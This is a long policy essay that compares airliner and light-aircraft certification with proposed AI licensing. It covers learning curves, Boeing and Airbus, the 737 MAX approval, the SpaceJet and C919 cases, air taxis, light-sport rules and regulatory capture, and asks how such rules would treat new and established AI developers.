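According to a 1980s study by the National Academies, a new airliner has to advance the state of the art to be competitive. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the risk of an overrun by sticking to proven technology. If the new technology performs worse than expected or arrives late, the manufacturer pays more and may lose part of its market.

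### Learning by doing

The first aircraft off a production line are also very expensive to build. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour used to build each L-1011. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first, because workers became faster as they repeated their tasks. The hours then rose again. Demand for airliners was volatile, so Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and the company lost experience whenever it laid off workers or moved them to other jobs.

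Leaving out a small term for the rate of production, Benkard's estimates come to

L = A × E<sup>−0.63</sup>

E<sub>next year</sub> = 0.61E + q

where L is the labour needed for one aircraft, A is a constant, E is the company's stock of experience and q is the number of aircraft it builds in the year. Doubling the stock of experience reduces labour by about 35%. The 0.61 means that a company loses 39% of its experience each year and has to replace it by building more aircraft.

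If output is steady, experience settles at about 2.6 years' production. A company that builds 40 aircraft a year has four times the experience of one that builds ten, and needs about 42% as much labour per aircraft. The smaller company can catch up only by selling more, and until it does, it has to match the prices of a rival with much lower costs. In 1972 the L-1011 sold for 48% of what it cost to build.

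Production experience carried over only partly, even between versions of the same aircraft. When Lockheed introduced a shorter L-1011, only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with those for earlier models. An established manufacturer therefore loses part of its advantage when it introduces a new design, though it still has other aircraft to sell in the meantime.

Benkard's 2004 paper combined the learning curve with estimates of demand and development costs to simulate the wide-body market. On average, the simulated market had 3.8 firms, each making one type of aircraft. Firms lost money at first and took 10 to 15 years to become profitable, if they ever did. About 40% of aircraft programmes never recovered their costs. The model reproduced the L-1011's prices fairly well and predicted Lockheed's exit to within a year of its actual exit. The learning curve and development costs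 are therefore enough to produce a market with very few firms, although the development costs in the model include whatever Lockheed and Boeing spent on certification.

A market with so few firms can still serve its customers fairly well. A planner trying to maximise the combined benefit to airlines and manufacturers would have kept only 2.4 firms on average, partly to avoid paying for so many competing designs. Capping the largest firm's share of sales at 51% or 60% reduced the combined benefit in more than 90% of Benkard's simulations. But the competing firms together built about 2.5 times as many aircraft as a monopolist safe from new entrants would have.

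### Common fleets, mergers and state support

Airlines save money by flying few types of aircraft, because pilots and mechanics need less training and the airline can keep a smaller stock of spare parts. A new manufacturer must therefore offer an aircraft good enough to make up for the cost of adding another type to the fleet. Part of this cost comes from regulation, because pilots need a separate qualification for each type of airliner.

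The advantage this gives Boeing and Airbus is hard to quantify, but Boeing's contracts with American, Delta and Continental in 1996 and 1997 give some idea. The three airlines agreed to buy only from Boeing for 20 years. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that these deals closed about 11% of the world market to other manufacturers. The European Commission approved Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas on the condition that Boeing promise not to enforce them.

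The merger with McDonnell Douglas immediately raised Boeing's share of the large-airliner market only from 64% to 70%, by the European Commission's count. But it removed the last American rival that might have recovered, though by then McDonnell Douglas would have needed billions of dollars for new designs.

Government loans added a competitor by letting Airbus survive the years of losses that a new manufacturer has to expect, but they also made the market harder for companies without such help. Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* estimates that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and the European Community agreed to limit subsidies in 1992, which is consistent with a 5% increase in manufacturers' marginal costs. Because this estimate covers companies already in business, it does not show whether Airbus could have started without subsidies.

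### How much of the cost is certification?

Published estimates of certification's share of the cost of a new airliner are too weak to rely on. A marketing article by Siemens, which sells engineering software, says without giving a source that certifying a commercial aircraft costs more than $100 million. $100 million would be less than 1% of what the 787 cost to develop. But the same article says certification can cost as much as development itself, which would make it half of the total.

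The cost of certifying an airliner is hard to separate from the cost of developing it because much of the work serves both purposes. A manufacturer would test its wings to breaking point and fly prototypes for many hours even if no law required it, since airlines would not buy an untested aircraft. Certification adds only the extra tests, the documents, the design changes made solely to comply, and any delay. Companies do not normally list these costs separately from other engineering costs in their accounts.

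Part of the extra expense can be measured where two regulators disagree. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 1992 that European authorities had interpreted the same rule on engine explosions more strictly than the FAA had. Douglas officials said several such differences cost the company $21 million on the MD-11, the successor to the DC-10. That is less than 1% of what Lockheed spent developing the L-1011, but it covers only the disagreements between regulators, so the full cost of certification must have been higher.

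Testing time is no better a measure. According to Lynceans' *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?*, the Douglas DC-9 had the shortest certification period on record, at 205 days in 1965. China's C919 received its Chinese certificate more than five years after its first flight. The difference comes partly from stricter rules and more complicated aircraft, and partly from the Chinese manufacturer's inexperience.

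Benkard's simulation allows a rough answer without the missing figure. When he added $500 million to the cost of developing a small wide-body, an increase of about a sixth, the average number of firms fell only from 3.8 to 3.7 and prices rose by less than 1%. Airlines lost some variety, as manufacturers moved towards smaller aircraft and yearly sales of medium-sized ones fell from 60 to 33.

If certification costs a few hundred million dollars, abolishing it would probably not have brought many more wide-body makers into the market. But limits on computing power restricted the model to four firms at a time, so it could not include a fifth or sixth that lower costs might have attracted. The model's potential entrants were also all companies that already built aircraft. An outsider would have more to learn about certification, and might be put off by a cost that an experienced company could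 absorb.

### Other aircraft under the same and different rules

American certification is much older than the duopoly. The Commerce Department issued the first type certificate in March 1927, for a small biplane called the Buhl Airster, and many companies built certified airliners for decades afterwards. Certification therefore does not by itself reduce an industry to two companies. But the 1920s rules required far less than today's, and the stricter rules that followed could have contributed to the duopoly.

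Business jets are a better test because the larger ones belong to the same transport category as airliners, and Gulfstream, Dassault, Textron, Embraer and Bombardier all sell them. A business jet costs much less to develop than an airliner, and its owner rarely cares whether it shares parts with a large fleet. Bombardier knew how to get both kinds of aircraft certified, but it gave up airliners and kept making business jets because it lacked the money and sales to compete with Boeing and Airbus.

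Military aircraft makers also consolidated, although the armed forces approve their own aircraft and do not need an FAA type certificate. The US Defense Department counted eight American suppliers of fixed-wing aircraft in the 1990s and three in 2022. Budgets shrank after the Cold War, and in 1993 the Pentagon told its contractors to expect mergers. This shows that the number of aircraft makers can fall to a few without civil certification. It is weaker evidence than the business jet case, because the armed forces impose demanding tests of their own and a single customer decides how many suppliers survive.

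### The SpaceJet and the C919

Mitsubishi's SpaceJet is the clearest case of certification stopping a new airliner. The Japanese company launched it in 2008 as a regional jet (a small airliner for short routes) with about 90 seats, and planned to deliver the first in 2013. It first flew in 2015. In 2017 Mitsubishi postponed deliveries by another two years to rearrange the electronics and wiring so that the aircraft would meet certification requirements. The company suspended most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the project in February 2023, after spending about 1 trillion yen (more than $7 billion).

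Mitsubishi had built military aircraft for decades and made wings for the Boeing 787. But Japan had not certified an airliner of its own since the 1960s, and when Mitsubishi cancelled the SpaceJet, it admitted that it had not understood at the start how complex certification was. The FDA made faster decisions for drug companies it knew from past submissions. Both cases suggest that applicants who have been through the process before have an advantage that newcomers cannot quickly buy.

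The SpaceJet also faced obstacles besides certification. Contracts between the big American airlines and their pilots' unions limit the size and weight of the jets that regional partners may fly, and the main version of the SpaceJet was too heavy, so Mitsubishi would have had trouble selling it in its most important market even with an FAA certificate. The pandemic then cut demand for new aircraft. And since the SpaceJet was a regional jet, its success would have given Embraer a rival without changing the market for larger airliners.

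The C919, built by the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), competes directly with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. COMAC obtained Chinese certification for it in 2022. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each certify new airliners for use in their own territory, as a later GAO report explains, so the Chinese certificate does not clear the plane for use in either.

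By July 2026, European test pilots had nearly finished flying the C919 and had found no major problems with its hardware, according to sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The flights are part of the third of EASA's four certification steps, and the sources did not expect a certificate soon. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the advisory firm Tianlux, still described Western approval as taking several years.

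COMAC loses sales because the C919 lacks Western certification. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that certification would improve the aircraft's prospects (Chen 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*). The C919 made its first scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Mongolia, only in August 2026 (Euronews 2026, *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?*). Wu notes that Chinese airlines operate all of its foreign routes.

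Yet COMAC has also been slow in China, where it needs no Western approval and sells largely to state-owned airlines. Chen reported that COMAC had delivered 37 C919s in about three years of service, roughly two weeks' output for Airbus. The C919 also depends on Western engines, and the United States suspended exports of engine technology to COMAC for several weeks in 2025. The need for foreign certification therefore explains why the C919 has hardly any market abroad, but not why COMAC builds so few.

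Some countries accept Chinese certification. According to Wu, airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have nine of COMAC's smaller C909 jets, which have carried more than 700,000 passengers there. Air Cambodia agreed in July 2026 to buy 20. Wu argues that financing and reliable maintenance matter as well as a regulator's approval.

The C919 also shows how approval can become entangled in trade disputes. According to NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026), observers blamed Europe's slow approval of the Chinese jet for delays to Airbus deliveries in China. If they are right, the European process that holds back Airbus's would-be competitor also caused Airbus to lose sales, or at least delayed them.

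### How Embraer reached foreign markets

Embraer of Brazil went through certification abroad and grew. The Brazilian government founded it in 1969, and its first product was the Bandeirante, a small turboprop airliner. Brazil built a certification authority alongside the company and signed an agreement with the United States in the 1970s that helped each country accept the other's technical findings. The FAA certified the Bandeirante in 1978, the year Congress deregulated American air travel and small airlines began looking for such aircraft.

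Embraer repeated this with larger aircraft, selling regional jets with up to 50 seats in the 1990s and jets with 70 to more than 100 in the 2000s. In February 2018 the Brazilian, American and European authorities all certified its E190-E2 on the same day. In 1978 an unknown Brazilian manufacturer was a risky supplier for an American airline, but the FAA's approval at least assured the airline about safety. Certification helped Embraer much as a trusted certificate would help the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's market.

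Embraer has certified its airliners but is not a full rival to Boeing and Airbus, and has not yet built a direct competitor to the main A320 and 737 models. It depended on state ownership until 1994 and on subsidised export finance after that, and it moved from small aircraft to larger ones over four decades. Mitsubishi tried to start with a jet of about 90 seats, when neither the company nor the Japanese authorities had recent experience of certifying an airliner.

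Airbus also succeeded as a new entrant under certification. Its first aircraft, the A300, received an FAA certificate in 1974, and an order from Eastern Air Lines in 1978 gave it a foothold in the United States. Airbus started with the staff and factories of established European manufacturers, and with government money.

### What carries over to AI

Development costs, learning by doing and airlines' preference for fleets of similar aircraft account for most of the concentration among airliner makers. The business-jet market shows that more companies can survive under the same rules. The airliner market therefore does not support a prediction that licensing would leave only two AI developers.

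Of the reasons so few companies build airliners, high development costs are the most likely to recur in AI. Airliner factories also need less labour per plane as they gain experience, and the hundredth L-1011 took far less than the first. AI has no close counterpart to this, because a developer can copy a finished model almost for free. A small developer would still pay more for chips than a company that orders them in bulk, but it would not have to sell its first hundred copies at half their cost to gain experience. Other things being equal, AI could support more companies than airliner manufacturing does.

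Certification is a small share of an airliner's cost, but an AI licence could still be expensive. In Benkard's simulation the median aircraft design stays on sale for 22 years, so an approval that cost $100 million would come to about $4.5 million a year. An AI developer that replaced its model every year would pay the full $100 million annually if each new model needed a complete review. A one-year wait for approval would also matter more for the AI developer, because it would last as long as the model's whole time on the market, compared with less than a twentieth of the aircraft's.

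The SpaceJet case supports a narrower worry that a capable, well-funded AI company can still fail if it does not know what the regulator expects. A regulator could lower that risk by publishing its requirements and letting newcomers start with simpler models, as Embraer started with small aircraft.

The C919's difficulties abroad suggest that if each country insisted on its own tests, licensing would restrict foreign developers most. A Chinese developer without American approval could lose the American market even if its model performed well at home, and American developers could face the same treatment in China. Agreements between countries to accept each other's test results, like the one between Brazil and the United States, would keep those markets open. Such agreements would be harder to reach for AI, because governments would have to share information about cyberattacks and biological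 weapons that they might prefer to keep secret.

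## How certification rules treat new, small and established aircraft makers

When Bombardier and Boeing sought FAA approval for single-aisle jets in the 2010s, the agency held them to different rules. Bombardier's CSeries was an all-new design, so every part had to meet recent standards. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, and some parts only had to meet that year's standards. A company's burden therefore depends on how the rules treat its design and staff, as well as on how demanding the rules are.

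### Changing an old design instead of certifying a new one

An amended type certificate approves a changed version of a certified aircraft. The regulation that governs it, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, goes by the name of the changed product rule. The changed parts, and any others that the change affects, must normally meet the standards in force when the company applies. The company may use older standards in three cases:

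- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- The FAA finds that the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical to meet.

A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones. It overhauled the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were submitting fewer completely new designs and more old ones with many changes, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000).

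Suppose certifying a completely new airliner costs $400 million and certifying a new version of an existing one costs $100 million. A newcomer then pays $300 million more than an established company that is updating an old model. If stricter rules double both costs, the gap grows to $600 million. If both companies had to certify each version from scratch, stricter rules would raise their costs equally.

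The established company paid for its first certificate, but it has had decades of sales to recover the money. A newcomer gets the same advantage once it has a certified aircraft of its own, because it can add later models to that aircraft's certificate. Embraer, for example, added the E190-E2 to the certificate of its earlier jets.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). It had new engines, new winglets and a partly new structure, and it burned less fuel than the version before. The standards it had to meet ranged in date from 1967 to 2012, when Boeing applied for certification, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

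Boeing applied on 30 June 2012 and received its approval on 8 March 2017. An application to change an airliner is valid for five years, so Boeing finished with less than four months left. If it had missed that deadline, it would have had to choose a later application date and meet any standards that had changed in the meantime.

Keeping the old design also made the MAX easier to sell to airlines that wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Pizza in Motion's *Did Boeing Promise Southwest Millions Of Dollars* (2019) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Boeing promised to pay Southwest Airlines, the MAX's biggest customer, $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed extra simulator training. The report attributes this to Rick Ludtke, a Boeing engineer, and a second person involved in the aircraft's development. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee also described a rebate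 of that size (openparliament.ca, 2020). Southwest had ordered about 280 of the aircraft, so requiring the training could have cost Boeing about $280 million.

### What the 737 MAX's approval left out

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically, using readings from a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

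The House Transportation Committee traced part of the problem to Boeing's wish to limit the scope of the approval. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later got the FAA's consent to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

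Boeing also used the exception for impractical standards, which a newcomer with an all-new aircraft could not have done. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, which left the 737 as the only Boeing airliner without one. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

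The changed product rule did not cause the crashes on its own. MCAS was new, so the rule did not exempt it from a proper safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but badly for the combined effect of many, because it did not require anyone to analyse how they interacted across the whole aircraft. Some panel members wanted every change assessed for its effects on the whole aircraft, with criteria for deciding when a design is too old to keep and needs a new certificate.

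The safety argument for the rule is that engineers know a great deal about an aircraft that has flown for decades, and that a manufacturer that had to recertify everything might put off improvements. The panel noted that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, a period in which older 737s flew constantly. But the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which outweighed what it had saved on the aircraft.

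Congress ordered a review of the rule in 2020, but the FAA had not changed it by mid-2026. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), delivered in July, added 28 recommendations to the 14 the committee made in December 2024. One would have the FAA address the need for public notice and comment when it grants exceptions for impractical standards, which would open a request like Boeing's to outside criticism. Another would stop the FAA from considering later revisions of the standards when it decides whether a change is significant. That could make it easier to keep an old aircraft in production, because the growing gap between its design and the current rules would no longer count against it.

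Updating an approved AI model is comparable to changing a certified aircraft design. A regulator that reviewed only the changes would save established developers most of the cost of each release. But it would have trouble telling which parts of the model were unaffected, because further training can alter a model's behaviour on tasks the developer didn't intend to affect.

### Letting manufacturers approve their own work

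The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it delegates much of the work. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a large manufacturer can set up an approved unit of its own employees to make certification findings on the agency's behalf. To qualify, the company must have enough staff and facilities, and experience with the FAA's requirements and procedures. A company applying for its first type certificate usually lacks that experience.

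The unit is also a fixed cost. Thirty specialists at $200,000 each cost $6 million a year. That comes to $1 million per project for a manufacturer with six certification projects under way, and $6 million for a manufacturer with only one. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the MAX, more than many light-aircraft makers employ in total.

Smaller manufacturers can wait for the FAA's own engineers or hire independent specialists whom the agency has authorised individually. Hiring specialists spares a small company the cost of a permanent unit, but the company pays by the hour and has less control over the schedule. Delegation can also help newcomers indirectly, because when Boeing's staff make routine findings, FAA engineers have more time for other applicants, provided the agency uses the time that way.

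The safety problem is that members of the unit depend on the company for their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey reported by the House Transportation Committee, 39% of the members who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee documented four cases in the MAX programme where members failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, members knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, compared with the maximum of four seconds assumed in federal guidance. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

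Some of these instances did not break FAA rules, which makes them more troubling for anyone designing a similar system, because better enforcement of the same rules would not have prevented them. In a draft internal survey of FAA employees from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended examining whether the delegation system had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication between Boeing's engineers and the FAA's, but it did not conclude that the FAA should abandon delegation. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve individual members of the units that do delegated work. A bill that a Senate committee advanced in July 2026 would make the agency update its guidance on which findings it may delegate and which it should keep (Ryan 2026, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*).

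The AI equivalent of Boeing's unit would be a developer's own evaluation team. Anthropic's framework already relies on such a team for testing, along with an independent evaluator. If an agency approved developers with an accredited team more quickly, the largest companies would benefit first because they already employ the staff.

### Designs that the tests did not foresee

The FAA wrote most of its standards for aircraft that already existed. For novel features, it adds special conditions that must provide the same level of safety as those standards, and the company must agree with the FAA on what it has to prove before it can begin to do so.

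Established manufacturers also face special conditions when they try something new. Boeing needed them for the 787's lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA still grounded the aircraft in 2013 after two batteries overheated. But Boeing could sell 737s and 777s while it worked on the 787, whereas a start-up with a single unusual design has no other aircraft to sell.

Joby Aviation, a Californian company founded in 2009, is developing, for example, an electric air taxi that takes off vertically on six propellers, then tilts them and flies on its wings. The aircraft fits neither the airplane rules nor the helicopter rules. Joby first worked with the FAA on a certification basis that combined the small-airplane standards with special conditions. In 2022 the agency decided instead to treat such aircraft as a special class and choose suitable requirements for them from several sets of rules. It did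 not publish the final criteria for Joby's aircraft until March 2024. In a statement carried by TipRanks, Joby described its certification strategy as the result of more than ten years' work with the FAA.

Joby's dates for certification flight tests and passenger service have kept slipping. Joby Aviation (2025), in *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft*, expected the tests to begin in 2026. In July 2026 the company still considered itself on track for commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. By November Joby had delayed its first passenger flights to 2027, Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. It planned more flight tests of its own, and training for FAA pilots, in the first half of 2027, after which the FAA's pilots would begin the formal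 flight tests. Joby had given no date for its type certificate.

Waiting for certification is expensive. Joby's accumulated losses rose from $477 million at the end of 2021 to $2,786 million at the end of 2025, according to balance sheets on edgar.tools. *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026* (Moadel, 2026) put the company's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $278.1 million, or about $3 million a day. These figures are far above the cost of certification itself because they cover the whole company, including its factories and a passenger service that uses conventional aircraft. But they do show what a delay costs a company that must keep paying its engineers and production staff.

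Joby can afford to wait because it is an unusually rich start-up. It had $2.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September 2026 and expected to use about $400 million in the second half of the year. At that rate the money would last more than two and a half years. But it has raised funds by selling new shares, and the number of shares grew from 784 million at the end of 2024 to 1.01 billion. An investor who owned 10% at the start and bought no more would now own less than 8%. A company with weaker backing might not have found buyers for its new shares.

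Some of the delay comes from the companies themselves. Joby still had flight tests to finish, and its rival Archer had not yet completed a piloted transition from vertical to winged flight, which it hoped to do by the end of 2026. The FAA also allows some flights before full certification. Joby made demonstration flights in Texas and Florida under a federal pilot programme, and Archer obtained a certificate for demonstration flights in Los Angeles, at first only from runways. Neither arrangement allows the routine commercial service that both companies need to cover their costs.

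The Senate bill, S. 3885, is meant to make the process more predictable. The FAA would have 180 days to publish a certification plan for air taxis and similar aircraft, and 270 days to set expected times for steps such as special conditions. These times would not bind the agency, which could exclude complicated matters, and applicants could not sue over a missed deadline. Supporters include two young companies, Archer and Beta Technologies, as well as Boeing, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan Curtis bill to update FAA certification process passes Senate committee* (2026). An incumbent that wanted to keep newcomers out would probably oppose the bill, but Boeing had its own interest in air taxis, having taken full ownership of the developer Wisk in 2023.

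AI tests could favour familiar designs in the same way. If the official tests are built for models that write out their reasoning in words, a developer whose model reasons in another form would have to help the agency create new tests, and keep paying its own staff while the two sides worked out what those tests should measure.

### Why American light-aircraft production collapsed after 1978

Critics of certification often cite the fate of American light aircraft. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association counts deliveries of American-made civil aircraft other than airliners, from two-seat trainers to business jets. Single-engine propeller aircraft made up most of these deliveries in 1978.

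| Year | Aircraft delivered |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 |
| 1980 | 11,877 |
| 1983 | 2,691 |
| 1986 | 1,495 |
| 1994 | 928 |
| 2000 | 2,816 |
| 2007 | 3,279 |

Manufacturers mainly blamed lawsuits. American courts had made it easier to sue the maker of a product that hurt someone, and a light aircraft can fly for half a century, so companies remained liable for aircraft they had sold decades earlier. By the late 1980s, manufacturers said liability added as much as $100,000 to the cost of a new aircraft. Cessna stopped building its piston-engined models in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

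Cessna's next steps support this account. Its management promised to resume production if Congress limited the lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over light aircraft and their parts more than 18 years old. Cessna opened a new factory and started building piston aircraft again in 1996. Total deliveries tripled between 1994 and 2000.

The timing of the collapse fits the lawsuit explanation less well. About nine-tenths of the fall between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1983, before insurance premiums rose sharply in the middle of the decade. In those first years there was a deep recession, interest rates reached 20% and fuel prices jumped. Congress also ended a subsidy for veterans' flying lessons in 1981. The industry had just sold more than 17,000 aircraft a year, so buyers had plenty of nearly new ones to choose from. Even in 2007, with lawsuits limited and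 the economy strong, American companies delivered less than a fifth as many aircraft as in 1978.

The two explanations also reinforce each other, because weak demand could make a manageable liability unmanageable. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 old aircraft in service, and each costs it an average of $500 a year in claims and legal fees, for a total of $50 million a year. If the company sells 10,000 new aircraft a year, it can cover the bill by adding $5,000 to the price of each. If a recession cuts sales to 1,000, it has to add $50,000, which drives away more customers.

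In this example the burden falls on the established company. A newcomer has no old aircraft in service, so it should have been able to undercut Cessna and Piper. Few companies tried during the 1980s. Others may have seen too little demand, been unable to buy insurance at a reasonable price, or thought a new type certificate too expensive.

Certification cannot easily explain the collapse itself. The FAA did not suddenly tighten its rules for light aircraft in 1979, and the best-selling models, such as Cessna's 172 from the 1950s, already had their certificates. Under the changed product rule, the maker of an aircraft weighing 6,000 pounds or less can still generally use the standards in the original certificate when it changes the design, although the FAA may impose later standards for a significant change.

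The more plausible argument is that certification slowed the recovery. If new designs are expensive to approve and old ones are cheap to keep in production, manufacturers will keep selling the old ones. A new Cessna 172 was then much like a ten-year-old one that cost a fraction of the price. That similarity could have depressed sales of new aircraft for years, but the delivery figures don't show how much of the shortfall it explains.

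Two newcomers completed full certification in 1998, Cirrus with the SR20 and Lancair with the Columbia 300. Lancair's aircraft company later went bankrupt, and Cessna bought its designs in 2007. Cirrus also ran short of money and changed owners, but it went on to sell more piston aircraft than Cessna or Piper. Its planes had a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground, which the established companies did not offer. Certification did not stop Cirrus from overtaking the market leaders, though it started when Cessna had only just returned to the market.

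### Building an aircraft at home

Both Cirrus and Lancair had begun by selling kits. An American who builds an aircraft for education or recreation does not need a type certificate for it. The builder, or a group of amateurs, must do more than half of the construction. An inspector examines the finished aircraft, which must then complete a period of test flying away from populated areas. The owner cannot carry paying passengers in it.

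A kit maker can therefore sell a new design without first proving it to the FAA, as long as customers do enough of the building themselves. Amateurs have registered more than 30,000 such aircraft in the United States. Customers have completed more than 11,000 aircraft from kits sold by Van's Aircraft, a small company in Oregon, which is more than most certified manufacturers have built. Cirrus's founders sold a kit for several years before they designed the SR20, and Lancair used its experience with kits to develop the Columbia. Kits gave both companies some income and a reputation before they had to pay for certification.

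Amateur-built aircraft have a worse accident record than factory-built ones. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that in 2011 they made up nearly 10% of the country's non-airline fleet but had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal ones. On these figures, an amateur-built aircraft was about 2.4 times as likely as other non-airline aircraft to have a fatal accident that year. The difference per hour of flying would be greater, since amateur-built aircraft generally fly less.

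The lack of certification explains only some of this gap. Many of the accidents happened on an aircraft's first few flights or soon after a new owner bought it, when the pilot was still getting used to it. The rest of the fleet also includes business jets and training aircraft, whose professional crews or instructors lower its accident rate.

### Standards written by industry

In 2004 the FAA created the light-sport category for small factory-built aircraft. Airplanes in it were limited to two seats, a weight of 1,320 pounds (1,430 if they operated from water) and a top speed of 120 knots in level flight. The manufacturer did not need a type certificate. Instead, it declared that the aircraft met a consensus standard, which manufacturers, pilots and officials had written through the standards body ASTM International. The FAA then issued an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft.

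Companies entered the light-sport market quickly. The first aircraft received its certificate in 2005, and more than 100 models had come to market within about five years. Many of the makers were small European firms that already sold similar aircraft at home. This limits what the result shows, because some were selling existing designs to new customers rather than starting from nothing.

Cessna also entered the market, with the two-seat 162 Skycatcher, but being a large company did not help it. It announced a price of $109,500 in 2007, raised it to $149,900 in 2011, and gave up after delivering fewer than 200 aircraft. Much smaller companies such as Tecnam and Flight Design stayed in the market. The lighter rule did not guarantee that newcomers would survive either. Icon, a Californian start-up, spent years and large sums developing a folding-wing seaplane and went bankrupt in 2024.

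The safety evidence is mixed. By April 2009 six Zodiac CH 601 XL aircraft had broken up in flight, killing ten people, and the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to ground the type. It also asked for changes to the consensus standard, which had done too little to prevent flutter, a violent vibration of the wings. A year later an FAA review found that most of the light-sport makers it had visited could not fully show that their aircraft met the standard, as they had declared. The FAA nevertheless judged the category's longer-term record good enough to expand the category. Precise accident rates for such a small fleet are unreliable because they depend on a voluntary survey of owners' flying hours.

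The FAA brought a similar approach to certified light aircraft in 2017, when it rewrote Part 23, the standards for airplanes too small for the transport category. The new rules state the result a design must achieve, whereas the old ones often specified how to build a part. The company proposes how to show that its design complies, usually with a consensus standard. The rules also sort airplanes by number of passengers and by speed, so a two-seater does not have to meet requirements meant for a commuter aircraft. The manufacturer still needs a type certificate, and the FAA must accept its evidence.

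Supporters of the rewritten rules hoped for twice the safety at half the cost. It is not yet clear whether the rules have achieved either. Worldwide deliveries of piston airplanes rose from about 1,100 in 2017 to almost 1,800 in 2024, but much of the increase came from flight schools buying trainers, and most of the aircraft were familiar models such as the Cirrus SR22, the Piper Archer and the Cessna 172. The accident rate is even weaker evidence, because the typical American piston airplane is several decades old and few in use were designed under the new rules.

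In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still recommending that the FAA adapt its instructions on changed aircraft to the more flexible approach of the rewritten Part 23. Flexible rules can be harder for a newcomer to use than detailed ones, because an experienced company knows what evidence the FAA has accepted before. A first-time applicant may prefer a plain list of requirements.

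### The 2025 expansion

In July 2025 the FAA greatly expanded the light-sport category through a rule called MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification). The rule replaced the weight limit with a 61-knot cap on stalling speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the airplane up. Light-sport airplanes can now have four seats, retractable landing gear and electric motors. A company can therefore build an airplane similar to a Cessna 172 without a type certificate.

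This reduces the value of the certificates that established companies already hold, but it also gives them a cheaper way to launch their next model, so they may benefit as much as the newcomers. Airlines and air-taxi companies still can't carry paying passengers in light-sport airplanes, although flying schools can train students in them. Joby and Archer therefore still need type certificates for their main business.

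The new provisions for manufacturers took effect only in July 2026, a year after the FAA published the rule, so it is too early to count new models or compare accident rates. It took about five years to see how many companies would enter the 2004 category, and the Zodiac's structural weakness became clear only after several fatal accidents.

An AI licence could include a similar lighter tier, in which developers of low-risk models declared that they met a published standard and the agency checked a sample. Stalling speed is a fairly direct measure of danger, because people are more likely to survive a crash in an airplane that can land slowly. The compute thresholds in most AI proposals are a rougher measure and could place a small but dangerous model in the lighter tier.

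## Who writes the rules and who decides each release

Manufacturers helped write the light-sport standard that their own aircraft had to meet, and Boeing's employees approved parts of the 737 MAX. Regulators of a technical industry usually need such help, which gives companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour. Under AI licensing, companies would have that chance when officials wrote the tests and each time they made a decision about a particular model. American officials have been doing both since June 2026, although Congress has passed no licensing law.

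### How an industry gets the rules it wants

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. Companies want favours only the state can grant, above all limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose permission airlines needed to fly between American cities. It had not approved a new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

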